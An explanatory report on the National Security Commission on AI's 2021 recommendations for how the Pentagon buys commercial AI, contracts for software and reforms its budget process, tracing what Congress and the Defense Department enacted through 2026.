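# The National Security Commission on AI's 2021 recommendations on buying commercial AI and building government capacity

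## The commission and how its advice reached Congress

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body of 15 members that advised the President and Congress on what artificial intelligence meant for American defense and intelligence. It began work in March 2019, delivered its final report on March 1, 2021, and dissolved on October 1, 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, as vice chair. Much of the final report addressed the problem that companies were developing useful AI faster than the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could acquire it. The commission wanted those agencies to adopt proven commercial AI quickly, change how they contract and budget for software, and employ far more technical staff, some of them graduates of a new Digital Service Academy.

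The commission could only make recommendations. The main way for them to become law was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly act that sets defense policy. An NDAA had also created the commission.

### Mandate, members and open meetings

Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill for a national AI commission in March 2018, and Congress included the idea in section 1051 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. At a September 2020 hearing, James Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the work, said Congress had wanted a bipartisan effort that reached across the whole government (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*, 2021). Concern about China was another reason. Inside Defense described officials as increasingly worried that a competitor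 might overtake the United States in AI. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, the commissioners had to examine competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, data standards, the risks of military use, and ethics.

Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon chose two, and the Commerce Department chose one. President Trump (2018), in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, objected that section 1051 placed the commission "in the executive branch" while letting members of Congress choose those 12. He welcomed the commission but said he would treat it as independent of that branch. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* reported that the act gave the commission $10 million and 22 months.

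The members included Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Their employers' business with the government later drew a conflict-of-interest objection. The commission also included former officials such as Katrina McFarland, once the Pentagon's assistant secretary for acquisition, and academics such as José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University.

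The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued in September 2019 after the commission refused to give it records and information about upcoming meetings. EPIC relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand records from federal agencies, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires government advisory committees to open their meetings. The federal district court in Washington ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to answer requests under the first act. In June 2020 it ruled that the second also applied, so the commission had to meet in public and hand over its records.

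The commission held five public plenary sessions, totaling about 15 hours, and released more than 2,500 pages of material. The commissioners called transparency one of their two guiding principles, and after June 2020 it was also their legal duty. Briefing slides obtained by EPIC, NSCAI (2020), list October 2020 as the original due date for the final report. The U.S. House of Representatives proposed an extension in *H.R. 2500* (2019), its draft of the next year's act, and the date moved to March 2021.

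### The 2025 goal

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work write that the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies "must be AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's chapter *AI and Warfare* defines the term for the Pentagon to mean that service members have "baseline digital literacy" and the digital infrastructure and software they need to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations.

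This definition describes conditions but gives no quantities, such as systems in service, people trained or dollars spent, so two fair-minded observers could disagree about whether the Pentagon had met it in 2025. The commission partly made up for this by asking the Pentagon to set its own performance goals by the end of 2021. Congress took up that request in section 226 of the fiscal year 2022 NDAA. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, the section called for objectives and measures covering skill gaps, war games, logistics and business functions, which is close to the commission's own list.

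NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, released in January 2021, said the government trailed the commercial state of the art in most kinds of AI, including basic office automation. Pentagon data was scattered, messy or thrown away. Software updates and data-sharing agreements that took industry hours or days took the Pentagon months. The draft said of small companies hoping to sell to the Pentagon, "It is economically irrational for many startups to even try."

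### Buying and building

Suppose an Air Force unit records more drone video than its analysts can watch, and wants software that finds and marks vehicles in the footage.

The unit can license a finished product, such as object-detection software that a company already sells. This is usually the fastest route, and the company has spread the cost of development over many customers. But the software may have been trained on street-level photographs and miss a truck seen from above. The company also decides when to update it, and may keep the unit's data in a format that no rival product can read. The commission found that even promising Pentagon AI programs often remained tied to a vendor's proprietary software and data storage.

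The unit can instead pay a contractor to build the tool and train it on the unit's own footage. The draft report gives the example of Striveworks, a small business under contract with Army Futures Command and Army Special Operations Command. It sent teams of three to six people into the field to build AI for problems that units were facing then. A tool made this way should fit the job better, but the government has to explain what it wants, judge whether the result works, and settle who owns the trained model.

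The last option is for government staff to write the software. The commission pointed to the Air Force's software factories, which pair technologists with the people who will use the product. The unit then controls the code and can change it when the mission changes, provided the Air Force can hire and keep good programmers.

Real projects mix these routes. A government team might license a commercial model, hire a contractor to retrain it and write the connecting software itself. The commission made a recommendation for each route: proven commercial products for the Pentagon's business functions, easier contracting for companies new to defense work, and a software team at every combatant command, a headquarters that directs military operations in a region or field.

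The proposals on buying and hiring complement each other, since an agency with no engineers buys badly. Schmidt and Work called the shortage of people "the single greatest inhibitor to buying, building, and fielding" AI for national security. Griffiths, who led the commission's work on the workforce, had already testified at the 2020 hearing that when an organization cannot purchase the software it needs, the cause is often that its acquisition and contracting staff know too little about the technology.

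### From advice to law

The National Security Commission on AI sent Congress advice as it worked, whereas most commissions of this kind publish and disband. The commissioners wrote that describing AI at a single moment was "like trying to catch lightning in a bottle," and they did not want to hold everything for a final report. They issued an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and two quarterly memorandums in between. They also supplied draft executive orders and draft legislative text, which spared congressional staff from having to turn broad proposals into statutory language.

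The fiscal year 2021 NDAA was the first large test of the method. The commission sent its first quarterly recommendations in March 2020, while Congress was still writing the bill. Langevin and Stefanik sponsored 11 provisions based on them in the House version, mostly about the AI workforce. By September the commission had published more than 80 recommendations, and four commissioners pressed for particular sections at the hearing that month, while the House and Senate versions could still change.

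Including a program in an NDAA does not fund it. The 2019 act's formal title began "An Act to authorize appropriations." An authorization permits a program and may recommend a sum for it, but an agency can spend only what a separate appropriations act provides. Stanford HAI describes the NDAA as specifying the Pentagon's budget, a common shorthand that obscures the fact that an authorized program may receive no money.

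Provisions also differ in how much they oblige anyone to do. The part of the 2021 act devoted to AI, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, shows the range:

| Section | What Congress wrote | What it obliged the Pentagon to do |
|---|---|---|
| 232 | The director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's central AI office, "shall report directly" to the Deputy Secretary of Defense | Change the chain of command for two years, with an option to continue |
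| 234 | The Secretary shall find at least five management tasks for existing AI and run pilots using commercial technology | Try it and brief Congress by October 2021, with no duty to expand what worked |
| 235 | The Secretary shall assess whether the Pentagon has the expertise to ensure that the AI it acquires is ethically developed | Study the question and brief Congress, whatever the answer |
| 236 | The Secretary "may establish" a steering committee on emerging technology | Nothing |

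Section 232 came closest to what the commission had asked for. JAIC had been under the Pentagon's chief information officer, and one of the commission's earliest recommendations was that JAIC's director report to the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary. Section 232 mandated a direct reporting line, but after two years it would continue only if the Deputy Secretary decided to keep it and notified Congress.

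A pilot or a required study is weaker because an agency can comply in full and change nothing afterwards. Under section 235, for instance, the Pentagon could have met every requirement by telling Congress that it lacked the necessary experts and explaining what it would need to fix the problem. A briefing still gives a committee facts it can use in the next year's bill, and a pilot can show that an idea works before anyone pays for it at scale. But saying that Congress adopted a recommendation can describe very different events.

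### The steering committee

Section 236 put one of the commission's proposals into law without its main feature. The commission wanted a committee with three chairs. Two would come from the Pentagon, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The third would be the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence, the second-ranking official in the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. The three would connect new technology to military and intelligence plans and have the rank to make their organizations comply.

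Congress kept the first two officials as members and left out the third, the intelligence chair. It added five more senior Pentagon posts and let the Secretary of Defense appoint others, but only "officials of the Department of Defense," so the Secretary could not use that clause to add the intelligence chair. The Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security did have a seat, but that official answers to the Secretary of Defense and could not commit the CIA or the Director of National Intelligence to anything.

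In a footnote to its January 2021 draft, NSCAI acknowledged section 236 but dismissed it, writing that without leaders from the intelligence community, the structure would "not drive the intended action." At a briefing in April 2021, Work was still asking for the version with three chairs, which he called the next step after the change to JAIC's reporting line (Rev, 2021). Section 236 expired on October 1, 2024, three months before the start of 2025, the commission's target year for AI readiness.

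### The Pentagon's answer

The final report reached Congress in time for the next bill. That March, Stefanik said many of its recommendations would go into the fiscal year 2022 NDAA, Johnson reported in the trade publication MeriTalk. The commission's executive director, Yll Bajraktari, was more guarded. He told Defense Daily that the staff had about six months left to see some of the "low-hanging fruit" carried out, and that the White House and Congress needed to take ownership of the larger proposals.

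President Biden signed the act on December 27, 2021, after the commission had disbanded. Congress ordered more study of some proposals. For example, the commission had urged an overhaul of the Pentagon's budget process, and the act set up another commission to review it. Section 247, which ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* reproduces, required the Secretary of Defense to report every year for two years on each recommendation that concerned the department. If the Secretary intended to carry out a recommendation, the report had to give a plan, a timeline and any further money or legal authority required. If the Secretary thought it unwise or unworkable, or believed the department was already doing it, the report had to justify that view. Yearly briefings would cover progress and the funding for each activity.

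About half of the commission's recommendations concerned defense. In March 2021, weeks after the final report came out, JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, said of these at an event, "We're already working on two-thirds of them" (Breaking Defense, 2021). Taken at face value, that is about a third of all the recommendations, but "working on" could mean anything from a first meeting to a finished program. Section 247, which demanded a justification where work was supposedly under way, would have made the Pentagon show how far the work on each item had progressed.

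It is hard to tell from outside whether the Pentagon did so. Congress required it to send the reports to the defense committees but not to publish them, and no copy appears to be public. The closest public answer is March 2023 testimony by Martell (2023), the head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had absorbed JAIC the year before. Martell told Congress that the new team, on arriving in June 2022, "studied the comprehensive recommendations" of the commission while assessing the department's needs. This falls well short of the decision on each recommendation that section 247 called for. Section 247 also left out the intelligence agencies, although the 2025 goal applied to them equally.

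No reliable public figure exists for the share of the commission's advice that the government carried out, and any such figure would depend heavily on how one scored partial results. Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) says the final report ran to 756 pages and made hundreds of recommendations. These ranged from changing one official's reporting line to founding a university. The steering committee could count as a success, because Congress passed a section allowing for one, or as a failure, because the commission itself said the section would not be adequate.

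## Adopting commercial AI and the contracts to buy it

The commission's advice on commercial AI began with office work. In Chapter 2 of its final report, it urged the Pentagon to "embrace proven commercial AI applications" and give its offices incentives to use them, to save labor and money, speed up administration and inform decisions. The sentence is the same in the January 2021 draft and the final version, as quoted in SparkGov's *Key Takeaways From the NSCAI's Final Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

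In the draft, NSCAI listed finance, budget, contracting, travel and human resources as the business functions it had in mind. Robotic process automation would do much of the work. This software carries out repetitive clerical steps, such as copying figures from an invoice into a ledger. The commission expected the same tools to help with maintenance and supply chains. In its July 2020 memorandum, it had already asked the Pentagon to list the administrative functions best suited to AI (NSCAI, 2020). The pilots that Congress ordered in section 234 of the fiscal year 2021 NDAA closely resemble that request.

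The draft chapter sets no test for whether a product is "proven." A product that has worked for years in a bank's accounts department may fail on Pentagon accounts because the records differ. The commission partly allowed for this by making shared data sets for each administrative area the "critical first step." Software cannot spot a duplicate payment if two offices record the same supplier under different names.

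NSCAI still expected the Pentagon to rely heavily on traditional defense companies to build the large systems that AI-enabled warfare would need and make them work together. The six largest suppliers, including Lockheed Martin and Boeing, received 32 percent of the Pentagon's prime contract spending in 2019. Under NSCAI's recommendations, government software teams at the combatant commands would find, adapt and deploy existing applications, with smaller groups working beside units in the field. JAIC would build tools for problems that several commands shared.

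The commission saw intelligence work as perhaps the best fit for AI in national security, since so much of it consists of sifting, translating and connecting data. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* described a goal of automating many of the intelligence agencies' tasks by 2030. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to reuse the agencies' proven systems wherever it could.

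### The argument for buying sooner

The commission started from the premise that companies already had useful AI and the Pentagon mostly did not. NSCAI argued that many of the largest gains would come from using existing algorithms, some more than a decade old. If so, the Pentagon did not have to wait for research. In the *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work added that the business leaders on the commission were frustrated by the government's pace because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI.

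NSCAI argued that the Pentagon's own procedures slow it down. It called the core acquisition processes "sclerotic" and said that successes usually came from workarounds. It counted Project Maven, which began in 2017 and uses AI to recognize objects in drone video, among the "pockets of excellence."

The commission then argued that slow buying reduces the number of companies that sell to the Pentagon. A startup that must wait a year or more for a contract may run out of money first. The Pentagon also gave investors little reason to back startups, because it announced its technology priorities haphazardly and had no record of large digital purchases from firms outside the defense industry. Private investors therefore put less into AI for national security, and the Pentagon had fewer products to choose from.

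Delay mattered because of China. "My concern is actually that we are ahead but that they are catching up," Schmidt said, as reported by Defense One (2021). The commission's documents differed on how much time was left. The draft cited senior officers who feared the United States would lose its military-technical superiority within five years, while NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* put the danger "within the next decade."

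The premise about startups is plausible, but the draft chapter doesn't support it with a count of companies that tried to sell to the Pentagon and gave up. The inference from commercial success to military usefulness is weaker still. NSCAI itself wrote that employing AI is "a slog even after the science is settled," because someone has to prepare the data, fit the software to old equipment and persuade an organization to change its habits. Faster contracts would only let that work start sooner.

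### One purchase by two routes

The Air Force unit in the earlier example wants software to mark vehicles in drone footage. Under the standard rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the unit describes what it needs, and a contracting office researches the market, publishes a solicitation, scores the bids against stated criteria and awards a contract. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to rule. If the unit asks for a custom system, the contractor may also have to set up accounting practices that few software companies use.

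The regulation has simpler procedures for buying commercial products, and federal law has included a preference for them since 1994. So the commission was pressing the Pentagon to act on an existing preference.

The faster route is an other transaction, an agreement outside most of those rules. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys from technology companies, posts a short description of the problem. Companies answer with a brief proposal, the most promising ones pitch in person, and DIU negotiates terms with the winner. It aims to finish in 60 to 90 days. The company then tries a prototype on the unit's footage. If the prototype works and the first award was competitive, the Pentagon can move to full production without another competition.

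Even after a quick agreement, the unit still has to wait for money from the right appropriation category and for an authorization to operate, the security approval that lets software run on a military network. One part of the Pentagon may repeat a review that another has already completed, so NSCAI wanted each authorization to count across the department by default.

The software acquisition pathway, which the Pentagon issued in October 2020, is a set of rules for running a program. A program that follows it can also use an other transaction, which is a kind of agreement with a seller. The pathway excuses programs from much of the paperwork designed for ships and aircraft, and expects them to deliver working software to users at least once a year. Schmidt testified in March 2021 that the pathway did not go far enough.

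These routes already existed when the commission reported, so it mainly recommended getting people to use them. It wanted the Pentagon to train contracting staff in the full range of options and give them incentives to choose the faster ones for digital technology. The incentives matter at least as much as the training, because a contracting officer may be investigated for mishandling an unfamiliar agreement but probably not for delivering late after following the usual steps.

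Faster buying also gives Congress less control. The commission praised the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, a program to link sensors and weapons, for working out its requirements through experiments. In 2020, House appropriators objected to the same program's "absence of firm requirements, acquisition strategy, or cost estimate," as the commission acknowledged in a footnote. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a program that discovers what it needs by trial cannot give Congress a firm price at the start. Congress then has little basis for judging an overrun.

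### Coordinating the innovation offices

By 2021 the Pentagon had many small offices for finding new technology, including DIU, the Air Force's AFWERX and the Army Applications Laboratory. NSCAI credited several with results but called them "uncoordinated and under-resourced." A company could win a trial with an office that had neither the budget nor the authority to buy the product in quantity. The commission wanted the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to give all of them strategic direction.

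The Pentagon eventually adopted a version of this. Glassman (2026) lists six organizations that the under secretary, who is also the department's chief technology officer, now oversees, including DIU and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), JAIC's successor. AFWERX and the Army laboratory are not among the six, although many small companies first meet the military through the services' own hubs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* reported that the service laboratories and hubs would also have to show tangible results.

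### What Congress enacted

Congress started with JAIC, which had relied on other agencies' contracting offices to buy for it. Section 808 of the fiscal year 2021 NDAA gave JAIC's director authority to award contracts directly, up to $75 million in new contracts a year through fiscal year 2025. This let JAIC buy without waiting for those offices, but the cap was tiny compared with the Pentagon's total spending, and the authority covered only JAIC's own purchases.

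The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022 applied to the whole Defense Department. Section 803 made the commercial solutions opening permanent, a type of competition that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) runs. Section 833 required a pilot of new acquisition methods for emerging technologies.

Section 834 created another pilot program, for companies that had finished developing a product but could not get it into production. The Pentagon calls it the Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies program and has typically awarded $10 million to $50 million per project. Of the three sections, it best fits the commission's complaint about small companies because it pays for finished products in quantity. Its spending is a poor measure of AI adoption because it covers every kind of technology.

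The NSCAI had asked only for incentives, but pressure for a stronger rule continued. In 2025 an Atlantic Council commission on software in warfare called for the Pentagon to buy commercial software by default. Under that rule, an office that wants custom software would have to explain why no existing product will do. The fiscal year 2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025, moved toward this position with provisions on commercial buying. It also exempted companies new to defense work from several accounting and pricing requirements.

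### The Pentagon as a customer in 2025 and 2026

The executive branch made its largest changes four years after the final report. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the software pathway as the preferred route for software development and ordered programs to use commercial solutions openings and other transactions by default. The commission had sought wider use of the same tools through training and encouragement rather than a mandate.

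Hegseth also went further than the commission on large contractors. In a speech published by Joint Base San Antonio, he said the aim was to "transform the entire acquisition system" and move away from an industrial base that prime contractors dominate.

The Pentagon also began buying directly from the leading AI developers. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a prototype other transaction agreement worth up to $200 million. The next month CDAO announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. Each ceiling was more than twice what section 808 had let JAIC award in a year, though the Pentagon may have spent less.

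In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a site that offered commercial chatbots to its roughly three million personnel, starting with Google's Gemini. This comes close to the office use that the commission had put first. Determining whether it has produced the promised savings would require comparing how long the same tasks took before and after.

A dispute with Anthropic then tested how far the Pentagon could depend on a supplier. The company's terms barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other defense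 contractors.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

The Pentagon had agreements with several developers, and OpenAI announced terms for classified use within hours of the president's order, so no single company could withhold this kind of technology altogether. But the department still needed months to remove a product it had chosen to stop using, because retraining staff and rebuilding connections to other software take time, even when a rival model is just as capable.

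NSCAI foresaw that programs could become tied to one vendor's software. It proposed standard interfaces and a shared marketplace of data, software and trained models that any part of the department could use, which would make it cheaper for a program to replace one model with another. The commission did not foresee the question of who decides what the military may do with a model. Its proposals would not settle that question, which is one for the contract or for Congress.

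Government buying was still slow in early 2026, despite the reforms. The Reagan Foundation's *2026 NSIB Report Card* (2026), a yearly assessment of the companies and institutions behind defense technology, listed procurement, funding and coordination among the government failures that hold back progress.

### Advice from the sellers

Executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sat on the commission, which advised the government to buy more of their industry's products and services. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, publicly supported the result, calling it a "wake-up call," Defense One reported. One proposal was to buy computing and storage services from "a pool of vetted cloud providers" on terms negotiated in advance. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The Pentagon had been trying to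 buy a department-wide cloud since before the commission first met, so the commission did not cause that award, but the award shows how directly the advice matched the commissioners' business interests.

Schmidt, the chair, and Work, the vice chair, both had ties to AI companies. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he led the commission. It found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule, but his disclosures to the government were not public, so outsiders could not compare his holdings with the recommendations as the commission wrote them. Work chaired the board of SparkGov, an AI vendor that used the final report to argue that the Pentagon must rely on commercially derived AI.

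Defenders of the commission can answer that Congress wanted people who had used AI in large organizations, and in 2018 most of them worked for technology companies. Several recommendations also went against the interests of the largest firms. The commission wanted government teams that write their own software, systems that do not tie the Pentagon to one vendor, and easier contracts for startups. It warned about consolidation in the AI industry and, according to VentureBeat, proposed $40 billion to "expand and democratize" AI research and development.

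These replies are good evidence against the charge that commissioners steered contracts to their own employers. They are weaker evidence against the broader worry that people who have prospered by selling AI will overrate its value to buyers. A commission with more skeptics might have asked for proof of savings before telling the Pentagon to expand its use of AI. Congress came closer to that approach with the pilots in section 234.

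## Changing how the defense budget pays for software

Faster contracting does little for an office that lacks the right kind of funding. NSCAI therefore also wanted to change Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), the process by which the Pentagon decides what to fund. Schmidt told senators in early 2021 that an "outdated, industrial-age budgeting process creates a valley of death for new technology," Acquisition Talk (2021) reported. The valley of death is the gap between a working prototype and a regular budget to buy it.

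### From request to money

The Pentagon has used some version of PPBE since 1961. In the planning phase, senior officials set priorities in a document called the Defense Planning Guidance. In programming, each military service turns those priorities into a five-year spending plan. In budgeting, the service works out the first year of the plan in detail, the Secretary's staff and the White House budget office revise it, and the president sends the result to Congress. In execution, which starts once Congress has appropriated the money, the Pentagon commits it, spends it and checks the results. Hale and Lord (2024) told the Senate in *Written Statement*, on behalf of a later commission on PPBE, that building and passing a budget takes at least two years.

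A military service that starts writing its fiscal year 2028 budget request in early 2026 cannot spend the money until that fiscal year begins on October 1, 2027. In that time, a team that updates its software every month would release about 20 versions. The money may arrive even later, because Congress often starts the year with a continuing resolution, a stopgap that generally forbids new programs.

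The delay does less harm to a team with steady funding, which can decide each month what to work on. It does the most harm when a new kind of tool appears between budgets. For example, nobody writing a budget request in early 2022 could have asked for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

### One tool, three kinds of money

Congress divides defense money into appropriation categories, often called "colors of money." Each may pay only for its own purpose, and the Pentagon must commit it within a set time. The Air Force unit that wants software to mark vehicles in drone footage would need three of them. The amounts here are invented:

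| Category | Amount | What it pays for | Time to commit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $5 million | Training the model on the unit's footage and testing it | Two years |
| Procurement | $2 million | Computers and software licenses | Three years |
| Operation and maintenance | $1 million | Hosting, user support and repairs | One year |

A few months in, analysts notice that the tool misses trucks under camouflage nets. Engineers propose to retrain the model for $1.5 million, which would also enable it to recognize boats. Finding the trucks looks like a repair, which operations money covers, but recognizing boats is a new capability, which requires research money. Because the engineers would do both in one round of training, there is no natural way to split the cost.

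If the budget staff classify the whole update as research and the program has already committed its research money, it cannot use leftover operations money to pay for the update. The Pentagon can shift funds from another research program, but under the limits in force in 2025 it needed approval from congressional committees to move more than $15 million or 20 percent of a budget line, whichever was less. For a tool with its own $5 million line, the limit was $1 million, so a $1.5 million update had to wait for the committees' approval. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 President's Budget Activities and Proposals* (2025) describes the same difficulty and adds that a manager who picks the wrong category may violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending money they do not have.

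### What the commission proposed

NSCAI wanted a single appropriation and budget structure for software and digital technology by fiscal year 2023. The drone program would then have one account of $8 million. Its manager would still have to find $1.5 million for the update, perhaps by postponing some licenses, but could do so without first deciding which budget category the work belongs in. This would help an office that buys a commercial product and pays to adapt it. It would help even more if government programmers built the tool, because they constantly switch between repairs and new features.

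The commission also proposed piloting budgets organized by mission. At present the Pentagon mostly assigns money to individual programs. To defend a base against small drones, for example, it may need a radar, a jammer and software to connect them, each with its own budget line. Under a mission budget, one official would control the money for the whole task and could move some of it from a jammer that performed poorly to better software. This would help buying and building equally, because the official could choose whichever worked.

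The commission's two spending targets would mainly help the Pentagon build technology. It wanted at least 3.4 percent of the defense budget to go to science and technology, up from about 3 percent in 2021, and at least $8 billion a year to go to AI research and development, up from about $1.5 billion. Marine Corps Times reported a 2025 deadline for the $8 billion, but NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* treats sums as annual from fiscal year 2022 unless it specifies otherwise.

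The same table lists a proposed $100 million fund to buy commercial AI for the Pentagon's business functions. The research figure is 80 times as large, which is surprising because the commission expected many of the largest gains to come from existing algorithms. The gap is partly because offices can buy commercial software from their ordinary budgets, whereas research depends on dedicated funding.

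### The case for the present rules

The categories help Congress see what it is paying for. If the drone tool's research budget tripled while procurement never began, a committee could tell that the Air Force had not finished it. A single account would make this harder to tell. The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) credits PPBE with letting many parts of the department give their views and making leaders consider costs several years ahead.

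Congress also has a recent reason to distrust budget flexibility. The first Trump administration moved billions of dollars in defense funds to a southern border wall. According to Federal Budget IQ's *Commission recommends DoD budget process overhaul*, this strained relations with the defense committees, and the Pentagon could afterwards shift less money without their approval. An article in War on the Rocks argued that Congress would never hand officials "blank checks." It added that PPBE is executive-branch policy, which the Pentagon can change whenever it likes. That is true of the planning documents and internal reviews, but appropriations law sets the categories and their time limits.

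Reformers reply that Congress could monitor results instead of spending categories. Hudson Institute's *The Pentagon Needs Budget Agility to Compete with China* proposed testing mission budgets with clear metrics, so that legislators could follow both the money and what it achieved. The PPBE commission argued more narrowly about the limits on moving funds. It scaled up the 2003 limits by the growth in each category of spending, which gave $25 million for research and $40 million for procurement. By that calculation, raising the limits to those amounts would give the Pentagon no more freedom, relative to its budget, than it had two decades earlier.

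The arithmetic is persuasive, but it does not address the complaint about the wall, which was about how the administration used its freedom. The Hudson proposal also works only if the Pentagon can measure what flexible money accomplishes, and the Pentagon has had trouble doing that in the one place where it has tried a single appropriation for software.

### The software pilot

That trial is budget activity 8, a part of the research budget that can pay for software at every stage, from development to maintenance. The Pentagon first asked for it in its fiscal year 2021 request, and Congress approved the first programs in December 2020, before NSCAI published its final report. Naval Postgraduate School's *New DoD RDT&E Appropriation Budget Activity* traces the idea to a March 2019 study by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. NSCAI was therefore asking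 the government to adopt generally an approach it had already begun to test.

The participants included an Army office that defends military networks against cyberattack, according to CSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored cybersecurity information center. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $402.8 million through budget activity 8 for its shared data platforms, according to HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities*.

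Bianco and Hujber (2024), in *Measure and Assess the Effectiveness of Navy and DoD Pilot BA-08 (Software)*, examined four of the Pentagon's reports to Congress on the pilot, dated October 2021 to February 2023. Programs had improved, but most had joined other reforms at the same time, so Bianco and Hujber could not attribute the improvement to the single appropriation. They also could not tell whether it worked better for commercial software or for software custom-built for the military, the comparison that matters most for choosing between buying and building.

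The pilot also leaves the two-year wait in place. Defense News' *Three steps to help defense innovation break free from its shackles* (2022) objected that the pilot did not make money arrive sooner or move more easily between programs. *Five First Steps to a Modern Defense Budgeting System* (2022), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, recommended that Congress expand the pilot, test budgets for whole portfolios of programs, and raise the limit on shifting funds from 20 percent to 50 percent.

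Funding for Activity 8 has grown but remains a small part of the Pentagon's research budget. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $866 million for it in fiscal year 2025 and a request of $1.99 billion for 2027, about 0.6 percent of the research budget in both years. The April 2026 document still calls the activity a pilot, although NSCAI set a 2023 deadline for a permanent arrangement.

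### A second commission

Section 1004 of the fiscal year 2022 NDAA created the 14-member Commission on PPBE Reform. Its chair was Hale, a former Pentagon comptroller, and its vice chair was Lord, a former head of Pentagon acquisition. After two years and more than 400 interviews, the commission issued 28 recommendations in March 2024. Hale said carrying them out in full could take up to five years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

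The PPBE reform commission proposed replacing PPBE with a "Defense Resourcing System." Leaders would settle their guidance by February of the year before a request goes to Congress, and each service would submit one document instead of separate program and budget submissions. The commission also wanted budgets to show money by military capability, somewhat like NSCAI's mission budgets.

The later proposal departed from NSCAI on software. It recommended letting research, procurement or operations money pay for the whole life of a program, with no new appropriation, because a separate software account would create "new funding barriers between software and hardware." For instance, if the drone needed a new camera for the updated model to work, NSCAI's plan could put the camera and the model in different accounts. The later proposal avoids this and needs no new account, so it looks like the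 better design.

The Pentagon published an implementation plan in January 2025. In July, it asked Congress to adopt the software rule and the higher limits on moving funds, and to drop the 20 percent test that penalizes small programs. It also proposed an Army pilot that came closer to mission budgeting. The Army would merge budget lines for small drones, defenses against them and electronic warfare, then move money among the lines within each group. It would give Congress 15 days' notice once the total moved exceeded $25 million for a research program or $50 million for a procurement program.

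All of these requests depended on Congress changing its appropriations language. Some of the Army's new lines appear among the amounts Congress enacted for fiscal year 2026. But in April 2026 the Department of War still listed software money under the old research structure, and software had no appropriation of its own. Smaller changes were further along. The fiscal year 2025 NDAA set a deadline of September 30, 2026, for rewriting the Pentagon's more than 7,000 pages of financial rules, and in July 2025 the department expected to meet it.

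### How much of this came from NSCAI

Several groups had reached similar conclusions by the time NSCAI reported. In May 2020 the Space Force told Congress that its most important recommendation was to combine budget lines into portfolios, according to George Mason University's *The DoD Budget Process* (2021). NSCAI, MITRE and Hudson all published on PPBE around the same time, and Acquisition Talk said they were revisiting the old idea of managing programs as a portfolio. Hudson had also called for a commission to study the budget process.

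The fiscal year 2022 NDAA included a mission management pilot (section 871) and the PPBE commission. NSCAI had sought reform in both areas, but the *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) lists both measures in an account of what became of the task force's own proposals. The task force was a group of House members that had reported in September 2020.

NSCAI's clearest contribution was political support. It gave members of Congress a reason to connect an obscure accounting problem with competition against China. Lofgren (2021), in *Mac Thornberry backs NSCAI recommendations on budget reform*, noted that Thornberry, formerly the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, took up that argument when he endorsed the commission's budget proposals. Congress might well have ordered the same review without NSCAI, though perhaps later.

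### Spending against the targets

The Pentagon's science and technology budget covers basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. It leaves out the larger sums for prototypes and for engineering finished weapons. In fiscal year 2025 it was $18.7 billion, less than 3.4 percent of the total defense budget, which was well over $800 billion.

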